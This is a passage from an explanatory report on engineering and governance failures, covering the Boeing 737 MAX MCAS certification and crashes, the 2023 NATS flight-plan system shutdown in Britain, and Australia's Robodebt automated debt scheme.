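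Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but under easier conditions than the crews later faced. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, and the test pilots felt the column grow heavy, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose dropping. The engineers did not simulate the false sensor reading that might cause the movement, so the pilots faced no stick shaker and no conflicting speeds or altitudes. The crews on the three Lion Air and Ethiopian flights had to pick out the same signs amid several other alarms, some of which called for different checklists.

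This was a common-cause failure, even though the backup was human. The sensor that set off MCAS also set off alarms that made it harder for the pilots to see what was wrong. A safety case that treats the software and the crew as independent layers of protection will overestimate how safe they are together.

The 737 MAX was certified on the assumption that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to one in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result "catastrophic", and that Boeing did not give the FAA this result. On each accident flight, the first MCAS movement of the stabiliser lasted nine or ten seconds. If the stabiliser moves at a steady rate, a pilot who reacts after four seconds stops it less than halfway, while one who reacts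 after ten has to undo the whole movement. The Ethiopian captain made his first correction with the electric trim about 12 seconds after MCAS started.

One pilot's slow response showed that the outcome could depend on reaction time, though not how long an ordinary crew would take. That was reason enough to measure the reactions of a range of airline crews with all the alarms sounding. The NTSB pointed out that a joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that existing ways of assessing human error in safety cases were not very satisfactory. The FAA still kept accepting assumptions about pilots without requiring a standard method of checking them.

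### More power, and no mention in the manual

In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve how the aircraft behaved near a stall at low speed. The change let the software move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times the original 0.6 degrees. A larger movement made sense at low speed, where the tail has less effect. But a false reading could keep MCAS active while the aircraft picked up speed, as happened in Ethiopia.

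Boeing reassessed the hazard after this change. Its pilots flew the new version in a motion simulator, and the company kept the "major" rating. The reassessment still did not cover a false sensor reading together with the alarms it would trigger, or how repeated activations would affect a crew. The engineer in charge of the MAX project, who approved the revision, later told the House committee that he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

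The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed also did not know about the change, although the agency's flight-test staff did.

The same month, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing argued that MCAS would work in the background, in conditions airline pilots would hardly ever meet, and that a malfunction would look like a runaway stabiliser, for which pilots already had a procedure. This argument was weak because the stabiliser moves continuously in a classic runaway, whereas MCAS stopped and started. Pulling back on the column interrupted an electric runaway on earlier 737s, but it did not interrupt MCAS.

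Boeing had a commercial reason too. It had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines gave the airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Drawing attention to a new flight-control function would have put that promise at risk.

In late 2016, the chief technical pilot told a colleague in messages that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator, The Phnom Penh Post reports. The pilot's lawyers later said the messages were about a faulty simulator. Either way, pilots who had never heard of MCAS could not know that the stabiliser would move again five seconds after each correction.

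### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA has too few staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. At Boeing these employees belong to a separate unit but remain on the company's payroll. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that several of them knew about the ten-second test and did not tell the FAA. In November 2018 the agency opened a formal action against Boeing, unrelated to the Lion Air crash, over "undue pressure" on members of the unit.

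The committee documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists. In the most striking one, the dispute concerned a design that left the MAX's rudder cables vulnerable to debris from an exploding engine. At least 13 FAA technical experts, four managers and a pilot recommended against accepting the design, but senior management accepted it. The committee took such cases as signs that the FAA had come to serve the company it regulated. Democratic staff wrote the report, which is a reason for some caution about that interpretation. The rudder dispute also had nothing to do with MCAS, so it is better evidence about the FAA's habits than about the cause of the crashes.

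Ending delegation would not by itself have corrected the assumption that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules, and the NTSB's account largely supports them on this point, because FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make that assumption. A government engineer using the same guidance could have approved the same analysis. Delegation did more damage by limiting what the FAA heard, because the people who knew of the slow response worked for the company that would have had to pay for a redesign.

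### Design, training or maintenance?

The Indonesian investigators' final report listed nine contributing factors and did not blame Boeing alone. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises the factors as a chain of events that Boeing started but that would not have led to a crash without the others. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) describes "an unbroken chain" of faulty design, poor pilot performance and maintenance oversights.

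The maintenance failings were serious. The replacement sensor was out of calibration, and nobody noticed. The Lion Air mechanic supplied photographs to prove the repair, but investigators found that they showed a different aircraft. The FAA later closed the Florida workshop that had rebuilt the sensor, because it had not kept proper records or shown that it had the equipment and trained staff for its work. The captain of the previous flight left the most alarming part of that flight out of the log entry, so Lion Air let an unairworthy aircraft take off again.

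Boeing also contributed to some of these failings. The MAX should have had an alert that came on when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, which would have pointed the mechanics in Jakarta to the faulty part. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought. Boeing had known this since 2017 and planned to correct it in a later update. Polek (2019) reported that Boeing made the alert standard after the crashes.

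Inexperience does not adequately explain the crashes. Both Lion Air pilots had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours, as had the Ethiopian captain, although the Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on them. Critics of the crews note that the Lion Air pilots coordinated poorly and that the Ethiopian pilots let their speed build up. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators counted a lack of proper pilot training among the major contributors. Critics also emphasise the flight to Jakarta, whose pilots survived the same fault in the same aircraft. That flight shows that a crew could recover, but it is poor evidence that two pilots usually would, because a third pilot helped them.

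The Ethiopian crash is harder to explain by the crew's ignorance of the procedure. By then the FAA had told airlines how to respond, and the crew did use the cutout switches. Ethiopia's final report in December 2022 identified the repeated MCAS activations as the probable cause. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had played a central part but objected that the report included too little about the crew, who in its view could have recovered by following the existing procedures. The Ethiopian investigators suspected that the sensor had failed because of an electrical fault dating from production, while the NTSB suspected a bird strike.

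The evidence supports both accounts of what happened, but the design deserves more of the blame. A better sensor repair or a better crew could have saved a particular flight, but sensors also fail on well-maintained aircraft, and some competent crews will respond slowly. The NTSB says a system should limit the consequences of human error. Boeing's design instead allowed the failure of one small part to destroy an aircraft if the crew responded slowly. According to The Phnom Penh Post, Soerjanto Tjahjono, who led the Indonesian investigation, said that "everything points back to the manufacturer".

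### Why the MAX kept flying after the first crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. In it, the FAA described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to use the existing runaway procedure and leave the motor disconnected for the rest of the flight, but did not name MCAS. Boeing named the system in a message to airlines a few days later, and many pilots were angry to learn of it only then.

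The FAA estimated in a December 2018 risk analysis that without a software correction the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on an update, because it expected the directive to keep the risk acceptable until then. The case for waiting was that only one aircraft had crashed, it had a badly repaired sensor, and another crew had landed it safely the day before. But the directive still relied on pilots to recognise the fault and respond in time, an assumption that had just failed in that crash.

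China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA at first said it had no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on 13 March after satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage showed how closely the flight resembled Lion Air's. Regulators elsewhere treated two similar crashes of a new model as enough reason to ground it, while the FAA waited for evidence of a shared cause. By the time the FAA acted, the fleet had been flying under the directive for four months. The FAA kept the MAX grounded for 20 months.

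### The redesign

The revised software compares the two sensors. If they differ by 5.5 degrees or more while the flaps are up, MCAS stays off. On the accident flights they differed by about 20 and 59 degrees, so the new version would not have moved the stabiliser on either. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the column. The FAA also required simulator training for all MAX pilots before it let the aircraft return to service in November 2020.

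Switching MCAS off when the sensors disagree is safe because the aircraft needs it only in rare conditions. But comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, and a false reading can still set off the stick shaker and corrupt the speed and altitude displays. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes a second redesign that deals with these problems. Five software monitors check whether each sensor behaves as expected at a given moment. At take-off, for example, the sensor should briefly swing to a high value as the nose comes up, then settle near zero as speed builds. If a sensor fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value. The pilots see an alert identifying the faulty side and can silence the stick shaker with a new switch.

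Boeing's engineers searched several million 737 flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every past failure of an angle-of-attack sensor. This is useful evidence, but it cannot show how the monitors would handle a new kind of failure. If a false reading gets past the monitors, the pilots can use the switch.

In December 2022, Congress waived a deadline that would have held two unfinished versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, to a new standard for cockpit alerts, as Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* explains. In return, it required the new sensor system and the switch across the whole MAX fleet, and Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* adds that Boeing must pay. This compromise removes a major source of false alarms but leaves the MAX with an older alerting system. The NTSB had wanted aircraft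 to show pilots which action to take first when many alarms sound together, whatever the cause.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

The FAA certified the MAX 7 in August 2026 and the MAX 10 on 20 October. Under the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the second approval set two deadlines for the safety upgrades. From October 2027 the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate for a new MAX without them, and from October 2029 no MAX may fly without them. The last aircraft could therefore receive the new monitors more than ten years after the crashes. The MAX 10 programme included nearly 1,000 test flights and came under a 2020 law that requires fuller safety assessments and more study of how crews behave, according to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026).

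The FAA still delegates work to Boeing, but in a modified form. For the MAX 7, the agency carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authority to act on its behalf for three years, and in July 2026 it let the company resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all new MAX aircraft, a power it had withdrawn in 2019. Before restoring that power, the FAA (2026) had its own inspectors and Boeing's issue certificates in alternate weeks for eight months, and the two groups' findings on production quality were comparable. The trial was a sensible test of whether Boeing's staff can judge if an aircraft matches its approved design, though it could not test whether they would report a flaw in the design itself.

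The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial of the company. In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged it with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility in a deal that postponed prosecution. In 2022 a jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot, the only individual charged. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the deal by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme, and that December a judge rejected a proposed guilty plea, according to the timeline in the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

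The department then agreed in May 2025 not to prosecute, and the judge dismissed the charge in November. Under the agreement, Boeing must pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and safety measures (Fortune, 2025). Families of the victims appealed and lost in March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that the court had no power to review whether dropping the case was in the public interest (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026). Prosecutors can revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

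Civil claims have continued separately. An Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. The criminal charge concerned what Boeing told the FAA, so its dismissal did not settle whether it was reckless to let a single sensor control MCAS.

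## Aviation: the flight plan that stopped UK air traffic processing in 2023

On 28 August 2023, a program at NATS, the company that runs Britain's air traffic control, could not process one valid flight plan. Unlike the flight software on the 737 MAX, which kept acting on false data, the program then stopped processing flight plans altogether. Controllers never received wrong information and nobody was hurt, but the shutdown disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people.

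### What the system does

Airlines that want to cross controlled airspace in Europe send a flight plan to Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across the continent. Eurocontrol adds waypoints, the named positions that mark out a route, and forwards the plan to each country along the way. In Britain it goes to a NATS program called FPRSA-R (Flight Plan Reception Suite Automated – Replacement), supplied by Frequentis Comsoft. FPRSA-R works out where the British part of the route begins and ends, and passes that part to the National Airspace System (NAS), which supplies the flight details on controllers' screens.

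NATS began using FPRSA-R in September 2018. The system typically handles 700 to 800 flight plans an hour at busy times and about 900 at the peak. It rejects a few, which staff correct by hand.

### How one plan stopped both systems

The plan was for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. It reached FPRSA-R at 8:32, four hours before the aircraft was due in British airspace. NATS published the route with its investigation of the failure, so outsiders can follow the software's search step by step.

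The message contained the short route that the airline had filed and Eurocontrol's longer list of waypoints for the same route. The software had to identify the British section in the long list and then find the same section in the filed route.

1. In the long list, it identified APSOV as the entry point to British airspace and SITET as the exit point.
2. It looked for APSOV in the filed route and found it.
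3. It looked for SITET, searching backwards from the end of the filed route, and did not find it. This was normal, because airlines do not have to list the exit point. French Bee had named the airway between two waypoints, GWC and LGL, and left out those in between.
4. It tried the next waypoint after the exit, ETRAT, which was also missing.
5. It tried the one after that, DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The filed route did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.

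The software had now placed the end of the flight's British section in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass before it reached Britain. If the software had ignored the waypoints before APSOV, it would have skipped the false match and gone on to LGL, which was in the filed route.

Instead, FPRSA-R raised a "critical exception", an error of last resort. It disconnected itself from NAS and went into maintenance mode to wait for an engineer. The backup took over automatically, received the same plan, ran the same search and reached the same impossible result. It also shut itself down, less than 20 seconds after the plan had first arrived.

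This was a simple common-cause failure. The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed, and was in a separate room, but it ran the same software as the primary system.

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, appointed an independent panel to examine the failure. The panel asked why the backup did not run different software, according to the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). NATS replied that it uses different backup software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but that writing, integrating and checking a second program is expensive. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic organisation that did this for flight plans.

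A cheaper protection would have been a rule to keep any message that had just stopped the main system from reaching the backup. The backup could then have kept processing the other flight plans, even with identical code. Frequentis Comsoft agreed with the panel that, with hindsight, the design should have included such a rule.

### Was it right to stop?

FPRSA-R protected safety by stopping, because it had no reliable route to pass on, and a controller who sees the wrong route for an aircraft may expect it in the wrong place. NATS checked radar data and safety reports from that day and found no safety incident caused by the failure. The panel agreed that the arrangements had kept flights safe.

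Stopping all processing is harder to defend. NATS told the panel that the software could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many. Frequentis Comsoft added that the system must never lose a plan, because later messages amend earlier ones and make no sense without them. A lost plan could also leave a controller with an aircraft on the radar and no details about it. These are good reasons not to delete a plan silently, but weaker reasons not to set it aside, sound an alarm and let staff enter it by hand, as they already did with rejected plans. A week after the failure, NATS (2023) conceded that removing the one message would have been "a better way to handle this specific logic error", while maintaining that the system could not be sure the data was correct. After long discussions with NATS, the panel still thought the system should have been able to isolate the plan.

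In June 2024, after the panel had finished its report, a NATS engineer rebuilt the original 2018 version of FPRSA-R in a simulator and gave it the same flight plan. That version also lacked the code to prevent the false match, but a separate check detected that the result made no sense. The system sent the plan to staff for manual processing and carried on with the rest. This made the panel's case much stronger, because NATS had told the panel that such handling was not practical, yet its own system had been capable of it for about three years. Frequentis Comsoft left the check out in 2021, when it rewrote much of the software to suit a change in the airspace that NATS controls from Prestwick in Scotland. NATS had not known that the check existed, so it had no reason to ask whether the new version still had it, and tests with more than 400,000 plans did not reveal the loss.

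The CAA can audit changes to NATS's systems before they enter service, but it chooses which to audit mainly by their risk to safety. It did not audit the 2021 rewrite because it thought significant safety risks were unlikely. That judgment proved correct, but it meant that nobody outside NATS and its supplier examined how much traffic would stop if the system shut down. A system can therefore escape scrutiny because it fails safely. The panel recommended that the CAA also consider the likely loss of capacity when choosing what to audit.

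### Six hours without automatic processing

| Time | Engineers | Air traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 8:32 | Both systems shut down | Staff start entering data by hand |
| 8:59 | On-site engineers try to restart the software | |
| 9:06 | They contact a specialist at home | |
| 10:12 | The specialist agrees to come in | |
| 11:00 | | First limit: 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives | First conference call with airlines and airports |
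| 11:53 | NATS contacts its own design expert | |
| 12:30 | | Limit falls to 60 an hour |
| 12:32 | | Stored flight data runs out |
| 12:39 | NATS calls Frequentis Comsoft | |
| 12:58 | The supplier explains how to isolate the plan | |
| 13:00 | | Limit falls to 30 an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | |
| 15:24 | | NATS starts to ease the limits |
| 18:03 | | NATS removes the last limit |

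NAS always holds details of the flights due in the next four hours, so controllers could work almost normally at first. But the details went out of date as flights changed their routes, heights and departure times, and staff had to type in each change. NATS told the panel that after about two hours the changes come in faster than staff can enter them, so a larger store would not delay restrictions. Some NATS staff did not understand this and expected to need restrictions only towards the end of the four hours.

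The manual fallback could handle about 60 plans an hour, less than a tenth of the normal load. NATS had sized it for correcting the few plans the software rejected. The control centre at Swanwick in Hampshire had seven terminals for typing in plans but only one printer to receive them, and the plans came out in a format that staff had to translate. Prestwick had two more terminals, but nobody there was trained to enter a complete plan.

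NATS estimated that handling 80 percent of FPRSA-R's load by hand would take about 200 extra staff, on duty around the clock for the seven busiest months, at an annual cost of £10.75 million. The staff would also make more mistakes than the software. The panel accepted that hiring them was not worthwhile, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements that would keep more flights moving. Once FPRSA-R was running again, it processed the next four hours of plans in about nine minutes. Because manual processing was so much slower, NATS could keep flying safe only by cutting traffic.

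The limits applied only to flights that had not yet left airports in Europe. Aircraft already in the air and those coming from farther away kept arriving, and staff prioritised entering their details. NATS also exempted 365 flights from the limits when controllers had room for them.

### Why the restart took so long

The engineers restarted FPRSA-R several times, and each time the same plan shut it down again. A separate system, AMS-UK, passes messages to FPRSA-R and keeps each one in a queue until FPRSA-R confirms processing it. Because FPRSA-R shut down before it could confirm this plan, the plan stayed at the front of the queue, and AMS-UK sent it again whenever the connection came back.

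Staff had set up a second queue to hold new messages and believed that AMS-UK was no longer sending anything, so they ruled out a single bad plan. They looked instead for a more complicated fault inside FPRSA-R. Frequentis Comsoft had built both systems and knew how they worked together. Nineteen minutes after its first call with NATS, it told staff to move the waiting messages to another queue, which isolated the plan. Staff could then restart the system, although nobody yet knew why the plan had caused the error.

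NATS has four levels of technical support. Engineers who each cover 50 to 60 systems are always on site. The next levels are specialists who know about five systems each, then design experts, then the supplier. Staff followed the procedure and went up one level at a time. 28 August was a public holiday, so the specialist was on call at home and spent 95 minutes travelling to Swanwick, and the design expert was not on call. NATS planned its engineers' shifts around maintenance work, so it had fewer specialists on site on public holidays even though traffic was heavy. The panel recommended matching engineers' hours to air traffic. NATS estimated that keeping specialists at both centres at all times would cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year, and the panel suggested doing so only in busy periods.

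With better procedures, NATS could have called the design expert and the supplier during the specialist's 95-minute journey. NATS found that people had suggested this in meetings that morning, but the team stayed focused on the fault, and no single person was in charge of the whole response. It calculated that without the delay for this journey, the supplier would have found the solution at about 11:23, too late to prevent the first limits. By the same reasoning, automatic processing would have resumed at about 12:52, just before the strictest limit began. An even earlier call might have saved less time than this suggests, because the engineers had already ruled out several causes by the time the supplier joined.

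### Cancelled flights and stranded passengers

NATS had forecast 7,536 flights in British airspace that day, and 5,592 operated. NATS initially estimated that airlines had cancelled more than 1,500. The CAA estimated that about 300,000 passengers had their flights cancelled, 95,000 had delays of more than three hours and at least another 300,000 had shorter ones. The panel could not check these figures with passengers directly, because airlines refused to share passengers' contact details. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million for airlines. NATS faced a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its delay targets.

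The disruption lasted far longer than the fault. Airlines had to decide which flights to cancel without knowing when the limits would end, and they could not easily reverse those decisions. By 20:30 no limits were in force, but NATS expected only four arrivals an hour at Gatwick, where about 20 would be normal. Aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, and Bristol Airport was still dealing with the effects a week later.

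Earlier warning would have helped airlines prepare. At 10:43, more than two hours after the shutdown, NATS first told Eurocontrol that it would need restrictions. Some smaller airports learned of the problem from BBC News. NATS worried that warnings about faults it might soon fix could cause more disruption than they prevented. Airlines and airports strongly preferred to hear early, even if some warnings proved unnecessary, and the panel agreed with them. Their view is persuasive because an airline can prepare for disruption without cancelling flights.

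### A rare event or a weak design?

NATS emphasised how unlikely the failure was. FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without a similar shutdown. The error occurred only when at least six conditions coincided. Among other things, the route had to include two waypoints with the same code, one before Britain and one after it, and the filed route had to list the first but omit the second and the British exit point. NATS argued that nobody can test every such combination, and its investigators recommended no change to how it specifies and tests software.

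The CAA's panel agreed that the same combination was unlikely to recur, but did not accept that this settled the matter. The industry knows that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. NATS's design document for FPRSA-R had covered the problem, but Frequentis Comsoft found the code more complex to write than expected and left out the necessary step. The panel would have expected both companies to test the documented requirement.

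The rarity of the combination also does little to excuse the shutdown. NATS could have prepared for a plan that made no sense without predicting this particular one. The record of 15 million plans is less reassuring than it looks, partly because it includes plans processed before 2021 by a version that could have coped with this one.

NATS and the panel also disagreed about the seriousness of a weakness that had slowed the recovery. NATS listed as a "minor" finding that it was effectively impossible to keep an up-to-date map of how its systems connect, but the panel called this a major finding. The events of that morning support the panel, because the engineers knew FPRSA-R and AMS-UK separately, but the solution depended on how the two worked together.

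The panel made 34 recommendations to NATS, the CAA, the government, airlines and airports. Several concern contingency planning, including regular rehearsals of major failures across the industry. Others deal with software testing, stronger financial incentives for NATS to avoid disruption, and the treatment of stranded passengers.

### What has changed, and the later outages

NATS first added filters to catch similar plans before they reached FPRSA-R. On the night of 18 September 2023 it installed a permanent fix, which stops the search from going back past the entry point. This removes one error but does not ensure that the system will keep running after the next unforeseen one. After the discovery in 2024, the CAA said it would work with NATS to make sure FPRSA-R keeps running when other kinds of processing error occur.

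The CAA (2025) counted 18 of the 34 recommendations as complete at the end of April 2025. The CAA's *Addendum* (2026), published in June, reports that the organisations responsible have completed every recommendation or made it part of their continuing policies and practices. NATS plans to replace both FPRSA-R and NAS in 2030. Early plans had aimed for a replacement in the 2000s.

The next major outage came on 30 July 2025, when a radar problem at Swanwick forced NATS to limit flights around London. NATS reported the problem at 16:05 and had the system fully working by 17:10, but airlines still cancelled more than 150 flights, according to AP's *UK authorities and airlines demand answers from air traffic control operator*. Topham (2025), in *Air traffic control failure an isolated incident, says UK minister after meeting*, reported that NATS solved the problem by switching to a backup. This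 time the backup did not share the fault, which is probably why the outage lasted about an hour instead of six, as in 2023.

A later failure put the air traffic control system out of action for four hours. Travel Radar calls it NATS's third major technical fault in three years. The Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, ruled out a cyberattack, told Parliament that the failure was avoidable and ordered an independent investigation. Part of the investigators' job is to find the cause, which would show whether the failure had anything in common with the one in 2023.

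## Government: Australia's Robodebt scheme and the automated benefit cancellations that followed

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used software to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits, often for debts they did not owe. The scheme, known as Robodebt, calculated the debts by simple division, without the statistical models that some governments use to detect welfare fraud. It was often wrong, but nothing in the software stopped the scheme, because its results were never impossible, unlike the one that made Britain's flight-plan program shut down.

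A different problem began in 2022. Parliament let officials decide whether to cancel a job seeker's payment, but nobody changed the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of how officials designed the scheme, defended it and kept it running.

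### How averaging created false debts

The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and recorded the income that recipients declared each fortnight. The tax office held employers' reports of what they had paid each worker over a longer period, often a whole financial year. DHS's software compared the two records. If they differed and the recipient did not explain why, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned that average every fortnight.

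Here is a simplified example in Australian dollars. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefit. The year's income is $26,000, so averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight. The software calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 for each fortnight on benefit, or $5,525 in all, although the person owes nothing. DHS could also add a 10 percent penalty, which would raise the demand to $6,077.50.

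The employer's figure and the division are both correct in this example. The mistake is assuming that the person earned the same amount all year. Australian law based the benefit on actual income in each fortnight, so that people would get help in the weeks when they had little or no money. Averaging counted wages from other weeks as income in those weeks.

The method can also hide a real overpayment. Under the same simplified rule, someone on benefit all year who earns $300 every second fortnight should lose $75 in each of those fortnights. Their income averages $150 a fortnight, so the software would find nothing to recover.

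### What automation changed

DHS had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt, but it used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, choosing those with the largest differences and strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the difference remained unexplained, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. DHS averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that the result matched their real earnings.

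Under Robodebt, the employer's total counted as correct unless the recipient could disprove it. This moved the burden of proof from the department to people who often had no evidence left. The demands went back as far as five years, but DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people towards the website, because the expected savings depended on using fewer staff.

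The government planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken staff about 43 years at the old rate. In September 2016, DHS went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, a pace that would cover the same number in about 43 weeks. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, officials removed staff from the process to do a year's worth of reviews in a week.

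DHS had good reason to expect that most people would not answer, because only about 40 percent had made contact in its 2015 pilots. Many letters concerned old claims, and the recipients had since moved house or stopped checking their government account. When people did not answer, the software averaged their income. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

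People who answered could end up with the same result. The website showed them an employer's name and an income total to confirm. Many confirmed it because the total was correct for the year. Nothing on the website warned them that DHS would then spread the total over the whole period. The debt notices did not explain the calculation either, so people could not tell what they needed to dispute.

DHS launched the system without properly evaluating the pilots and had scheduled user testing of the screens for 2017, after the launch. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. It also counted some wages twice when an employer's name appeared in two forms. Fixing these faults would have made the system easier to use, but it would still have averaged people's annual income across fortnights.

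The forecast savings also depended on officials' mistaken assumption that hundreds of thousands of mismatches from past years were all debts. A mismatch does not prove an overpayment, and staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising cases from each year, which had probably yielded most of the money. DHS later had to hire large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries, which reduced the savings further.

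### Why the scheme lasted until November 2019

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that they should develop the plan and work on the legal changes. Within two weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was necessary. It also stated, falsely, that the government would not change how it assessed income.

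The Royal Commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the legal problem had gone away. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later investigated six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that one of them intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 while officials were preparing the Cabinet submission.

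By January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many stories about false debts, and some people had first heard about their debt from a debt collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the responsible minister in December to explain why averaging gave wrong answers. Ministers insisted that the system had not changed and criticised people who complained. In the inquiry's view, the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point.

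The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme that year. DSS supplied a new legal opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no supporting legislation or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 warning but falsely said that DHS had since solved the problem by giving people a chance to correct the figures. The plan had always included that chance. The NACC found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 criticised technical faults but accepted that the debts were accurate given the available information. Ministers and officials then used the report to answer critics.

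People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where several members ruled that an average could not prove a debt. DHS followed their orders in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal the 2017 rulings of Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, or similar decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that an appeal would have made these decisions public, because the tribunal published decisions at its higher level but not its lower one. Few people therefore knew how often DHS was losing.

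Tribunal rulings and an article by Carney eventually led DSS to seek advice from the law firm Clayton Utz. In August 2018, the firm advised in a draft opinion that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. DSS never asked the firm to finish the draft and did not act on it.

Two people then took their cases to the Federal Court. In the first case (*Masterton*), government lawyers advised DHS in March 2019 that averaged income could not establish the debt. DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping the case would end without a ruling. In September, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, confirmed that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government settled the second case (*Amato*), and the court declared that averaged income was not enough evidence. On 19 November 2019, the responsible minister announced that DHS would no longer raise debts solely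 from the tax office's data.

An appeal usually decides whether one person owes money. A department that loses can comply in that case and keep applying an unlawful rule to everyone who does not appeal. DHS had little reason to treat its losses as evidence against the system, and the tribunal could not stop the scheme. In 2019 the government faced a possible court declaration that would apply far beyond one debt, and even then it avoided a ruling in the first case.

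### The Royal Commission's findings and the cost

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis. It also found that four oversight bodies, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal, had done nothing effective to stop the scheme. The inquiry said politicians had long exaggerated welfare fraud, although the evidence before it suggested there was very little.

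Because of the scheme, people went into severe debt, went without food and in some cases took their own lives, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that Katherine Prygodicz, the lead claimant in the class action, had twice faced demands for more than $14,000.

| What the government refunded, cancelled or paid | Amount |
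|---|---|
| Refunds to about 381,000 people | $746 million |
| Debts written off | $1.751 billion |
| Payments in 2022 under the first class action settlement | About $112 million |
| Compensation under the second settlement | $475 million |
| Legal and administrative costs of the second settlement | Up to $73.5 million |

The refunds averaged nearly $2,000 a person. The government refunded every debt that relied even partly on income averaging, including those of some people who really had been overpaid, so the refunds are not an exact measure of false debts. Nobody knows how many of the genuine debts were worth more than the cost of collecting them.

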